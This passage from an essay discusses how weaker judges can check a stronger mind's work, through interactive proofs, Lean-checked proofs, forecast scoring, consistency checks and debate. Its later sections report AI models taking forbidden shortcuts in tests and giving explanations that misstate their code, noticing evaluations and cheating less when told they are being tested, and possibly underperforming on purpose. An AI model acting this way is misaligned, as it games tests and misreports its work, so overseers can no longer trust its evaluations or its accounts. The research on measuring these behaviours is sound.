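The verifier only has to toss coins and rename points, and doesn't need to know how the prover works out its replies. But the result of each toss has to stay secret, because a prover that could see it would pass every round.

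In the Turing test, the weaker party has to tell the machine from the human, so a machine's win may show only that the interrogator wasn't very good. In the graph test, the prover has to tell two graphs apart, and the verifier needs no talent for graphs because it already knows the right answer to every question. Shieber used the statistics of interactive proofs to defend the Turing test, but his interrogator still has to recognise a sensible reply unaided.

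### What a weak verifier can check

Around the end of 1989, Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan found an interactive proof for the claim that a 3-SAT problem has no solution. Their method turns the problem's conditions into a polynomial that equals 1 for every combination of true and false values that meets them all and 0 for every other combination. Summing the polynomial over all combinations gives the number of solutions.

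Take the single condition "*x* or *y*", with 1 for true and 0 for false. The polynomial is *g*(*x*, *y*) = *x* + *y* − *xy*, and its four values add up to 3. Suppose a dishonest prover claims that there are 4 solutions.

The verifier asks for the sum over *y* alone, as a formula in *x*. The true formula is *x* + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 3. The prover needs values that add up to 4, so it has to send a false formula, such as 2*x* + 1. The verifier then picks a random number, say 7. At 7, the false formula gives 15 and the true one gives 8, so the prover now has to defend a false claim about *g*(7, *y*). The verifier repeats the procedure for *y*, then calculates *g* at one point and compares the result with the prover's claim.

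Two different straight lines meet at most once, so a lie survives a round only if the random number happens to fall where they meet. The full method does its arithmetic modulo a large prime *p*, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by *p*. With *n* variables, and a polynomial of degree at most *d* in each, a dishonest prover escapes with a probability of at most:

*nd* / *p*

With 100 variables, a degree of 50 and a prime near 10¹⁸, the chance that the verifier accepts a false claim is about 5 in a million billion. The verifier checks the claim in 100 rounds instead of working through about 10³⁰ combinations.

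Adi Shamir soon extended the method to a much larger class of problems, PSPACE. It contains every problem that a computer can solve with memory that grows only moderately with the size of the problem, however long the computation takes. One example is deciding who wins from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size, if both sides play perfectly. A verifier with an ordinary computer could become practically certain that a position is won without being able to play it out. Shamir's theorem, IP = PSPACE, also means that no problem outside PSPACE has an interactive proof with a single prover.

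Few real tasks have such a protocol. The method needs a claim that can be written as an exact mathematical statement, which rules out claims like "this treaty will hold". The theorem also sets no limit on the prover's power, so an honest prover may need more computation than any physical machine could perform.

The simpler trick with the coin also works in some everyday cases. A person who can't taste any difference between two wines can pour from a hidden bottle and ask a taster which it was. Twenty correct answers would show that the taster can tell the wines apart, but not that the wine the taster prefers is better.

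### Proofs that a computer checks

In mathematics, a more practical method is to have the AI write its proof in a formal language such as Lean, in which every step has to follow fixed rules. A computer can then check each step, so the judge doesn't have to understand the proof.

Experts already rely on computer checking when they judge AI proofs. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen responds to an AI proof of a theorem about interactive proofs. The theorem states that the chance of successful cheating falls exponentially as a verifier plays more rounds at once against provers who share entangled quantum particles. Yuen had proved a weaker result in 2016, with only polynomial decay. Yuen had not yet had time to look at the AI proof's write-up but presumed that the proof was correct, noting that there was reportedly a version in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

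A computer can confirm that a proof is valid, but people still have to decide whether it proves the right theorem. That can take a lot of work, as shown by OpenAI's result on Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind the strong nuclear force. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI proved that the quantum version of the theory exists as a well-defined mathematical object in four dimensions, which is half of a Millennium Prize problem. According to KITP's *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group*, this was part of a broader AI result about the theory of the strong force and completions of the Standard Model of particle physics.

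A committee of five physicists and mathematicians, chaired by the physicist David Gross, examined the proof. In its statement of 3 November (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026, in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*), the committee said it was checking whether the proof's definitions matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics. On 25 November Douglas and colleagues reported that the formal theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was really Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. It also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests, which no proof checker tests for.

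The committee's members could do this without being able to produce the proof, because they knew what properties a Yang–Mills theory must have. Fewer people have that knowledge than can run a proof checker, and they work more slowly. The committee released OpenAI's remaining material on the same day and marked every item as unassessed.

OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts on 6 October raised the same problem on a much larger scale. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts on unsolved* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them the next day because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. Three out of 722 is a very low rate, but it counts only errors found within a day.

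About 45 percent of the manuscripts came with Lean code, and the three that OpenAI withdrew did not, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). But Lean code doesn't guarantee that a paper's main theorem has been checked. Of the 290 results with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the code's headline theorem is a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main result, but a reader who saw only the words "checked in Lean" could easily think it did.

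Xena gives a small example of how a statement can go wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem concerns whole numbers above zero, but Lean's natural numbers include zero. A version that allows zero is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this version as a well-formed statement, though it would reject any attempt to prove it. A statement that is accidentally too weak is more dangerous, since a valid proof of it may exist.

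Any mathematician who knows Lean can spot the mistake about zero in two lines of code, but other statements are far longer. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem from them. That is reasonable evidence for this theorem, because a mistake in the list would probably leave a group out and make the statement false. It would be poor evidence for a claim like the one about Yang–Mills theory, where a mistake could make the theorem easier to prove.

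Just running the check can also be hard. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 13 million lines long. Xena's author lacked the computer memory to compile it and declined to vouch for it until Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### Waiting for the outcome

Although nobody can prove a forecast, anyone can score it once the outcome is known, even if they have no skill at forecasting. One common rule, the Brier score, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 70 percent chance. If they say so, they can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If they say 90 percent to look more confident, they can expect 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25. Forecasters therefore do best by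 reporting what they believe.

The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' average score per question against the professionals, where zero would be a tie.

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
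| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead in summer 2026 was far too small to be significant (*p* = 0.935). Individual professionals still took the top four places on a combined leaderboard and six of the top ten, down from nine the season before.

In the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to people and machines, bots did better. On 20 August, a bot called laertes was in first place, followed by two people and then two more bots, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. AI systems finished first and second, AFP reported in October in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

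These results suggest that the best bots are about as good as the best people. They also show that it takes many questions to tell apart forecasters of similar skill. A *p*-value of 0.935 means that the professionals' lead was about 0.08 standard errors. If that lead reflected a real difference in skill, Metaculus would need almost 600 times as many questions for it to reach the usual 5 percent significance threshold. A forecaster far above the human level would stand out after far fewer questions, but only if they were questions where better judgement helps.

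### Catching contradictions

A judge can sometimes find mistakes without waiting for an outcome or knowing the right answer. If a forecaster puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 60 percent and the chance of no rain at 55 percent, at least one of those numbers is wrong. Someone who trusted both might pay 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it rains and 55 cents for one that returns a dollar if it doesn't. They would then lose 15 cents whatever the weather.

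Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, applied this idea to three tasks where correct answers are hard to determine. A chess engine gave opposing evaluations to positions that were equivalent under the rules. GPT-4 forecast that sports records would get better and then worse, which is impossible because a record can only stand or improve. An AI system that made legal judgments granted bail to one defendant only after the researchers had added a felony to the defendant's record. The researchers did not have to know the best evaluation or decision in any of these cases.

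In a follow-up in late 2024, Paleka, Tramèr and colleagues scored language models by how much money a trader could make from contradictions in their forecasts. Models with fewer contradictions tended to make more accurate forecasts. Consistency can therefore give an early indication of accuracy on questions that will take years to resolve.

Judges can also compare a system's account of its work with the work itself. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks where it could take a forbidden shortcut. The automatic grader marked some solutions as cheating, but the model's explanations were so plausible that peralice at first suspected a bug in the grader. In fact, the numbers in the explanations differed from those in the code in small ways that mattered, so a judge who read only the explanations would have been fooled.

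Passing a consistency check is weaker evidence than failing one. A chess program that rates every position as equal never contradicts itself, but it is useless. A mind can also be consistent and wrong. These checks are good at exposing flaws in a system that may be better than people, but they can't establish that it is better.

### When no check is available

For long-term strategy, taste and moral judgement there is usually no proof to check and no outcome that would settle the matter.

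A strategy for the next 50 years produces only one outcome, and it comes late. Suppose one adviser makes the right decision 60 percent of the time and another 50 percent. A judge would need nearly 200 separate decisions with clear results to tell them apart with reasonable confidence. A government may face only a handful of comparable decisions in a generation, and it never finds out what the alternatives would have led to. Judges can usefully test the short-term predictions that a strategy relies on, but those tests don't settle whether the strategy as a whole is a good one.

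In matters of taste, people can often recognise work that they couldn't have produced. Most admirers of Proust could not have written a page of *In Search of Lost Time*. But recognition can be slow. In 1912 the publishing house where André Gide was an editor turned down the first volume, and Gide later apologised to Proust. People might take longer to recognise the work of a mind well above ours, or might never recognise it.

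Better moral judgement is even harder to recognise, because a machine with either better or worse judgement than ours would sometimes disagree with nearly everyone. In the many societies that accepted slavery, a panel of respected citizens would have marked an abolitionist as mistaken. Judges can check a moral argument for factual errors and contradictions, but two consistent moral views can still conflict.

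The usual substitute is to ask several judges and see whether they agree. The Marquis de Condorcet worked out in 1785 when this helps. If each judge is right 60 percent of the time, independently of the others, the majority of 11 judges is right about 75 percent of the time, and the majority of 101 about 98 percent. But if each judge is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority of 101 is right only about 2 percent of the time. An unfamiliar good idea tends to look wrong, so when an answer is beyond all the judges, their first impressions may well be worse than chance, and agreement then makes them more confident in a mistake.

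Judges also share education and culture, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of *ρ*, averaging the ratings of *n* judges reduces error only as much as averaging this many independent ones:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

With a correlation of 0.2, a panel of 101 is worth about 4.8 independent judges, and no panel, however large, is worth more than 5. Copies of one AI model would probably be much more correlated.

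Who is on the panel also matters. Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, far worse than the team of the ten best. People can tell which bots forecast well from their results, but in ethics or aesthetics they would have to choose the best judges by making another ethical or aesthetic judgement.

Another proposal is to have two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a weaker judge, on the theory that a flaw is easier to see once somebody has pointed it out. In a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues, two language models debated questions about a story that the human judges couldn't read. The judges chose the right answer 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without help. This is encouraging, but the judges had some reliable evidence, because they knew which quotations really came from the story. The researchers also needed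 an answer key to know that the debates helped. Nobody has such a key for moral questions, where judges might simply side with the more persuasive debater.

### What a system doesn't show

Leaving luck aside, any behavioural result, such as a correct proof or a pass in the Turing test, shows only the minimum that a system can do. A system that proves one theorem might have proved a harder one with more time or under other conditions.

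A lower bound on a machine's ability can be enough to recognise a greater intelligence. If a machine does something that no person can do, it exceeds people at that task, whatever else it can do. Lower bounds are much less useful for showing that a machine is not above human level. If a system fails all 100 attempts at a task, a tester can be 95 percent confident that its success rate is below about 3 percent, but only under the conditions of the test. Better instructions, more time or another tool might change the result completely. The system might also underperform on purpose.

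The last possibility has become harder to ignore because AI systems increasingly notice when they may be in a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models before their release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) that several properties that let people monitor these systems are weakening. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings, states that in 96 percent of cases in one set of tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation.

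A model can consider that it might be in a test without being sure of it or acting differently because of it. In Anthropic's own audit of the finished model, investigators examined its internal workings as well as its words, and a judge scored whether awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, this happened in 43 percent of the transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic published almost nothing about how the model's behaviour changed as a result, or by how much.

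peralice tried to measure such a change directly in Fable 5.2. On one task with an obvious shortcut, the model took it in 34 percent of attempts. When the instructions began with a line explaining that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7 percent. The older Fable 5.1 hardly reacted, with 57 percent before and 53 percent after. peralice calls the work very tentative, since it took only a couple of days and the comparison covers a single artificial task.

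That experiment measured conduct, and tests give weaker bounds on conduct than on ability. A system that proves a theorem in a test is able to prove it, even if it knows it is being tested. But a system that behaves well in a test may behave worse elsewhere, so the result isn't a lower bound on its honesty. To measure the difference, testers need to run the same task with and without signs of a test, as peralice did, but on many more tasks and with signs less obvious than an announcement in the first line.
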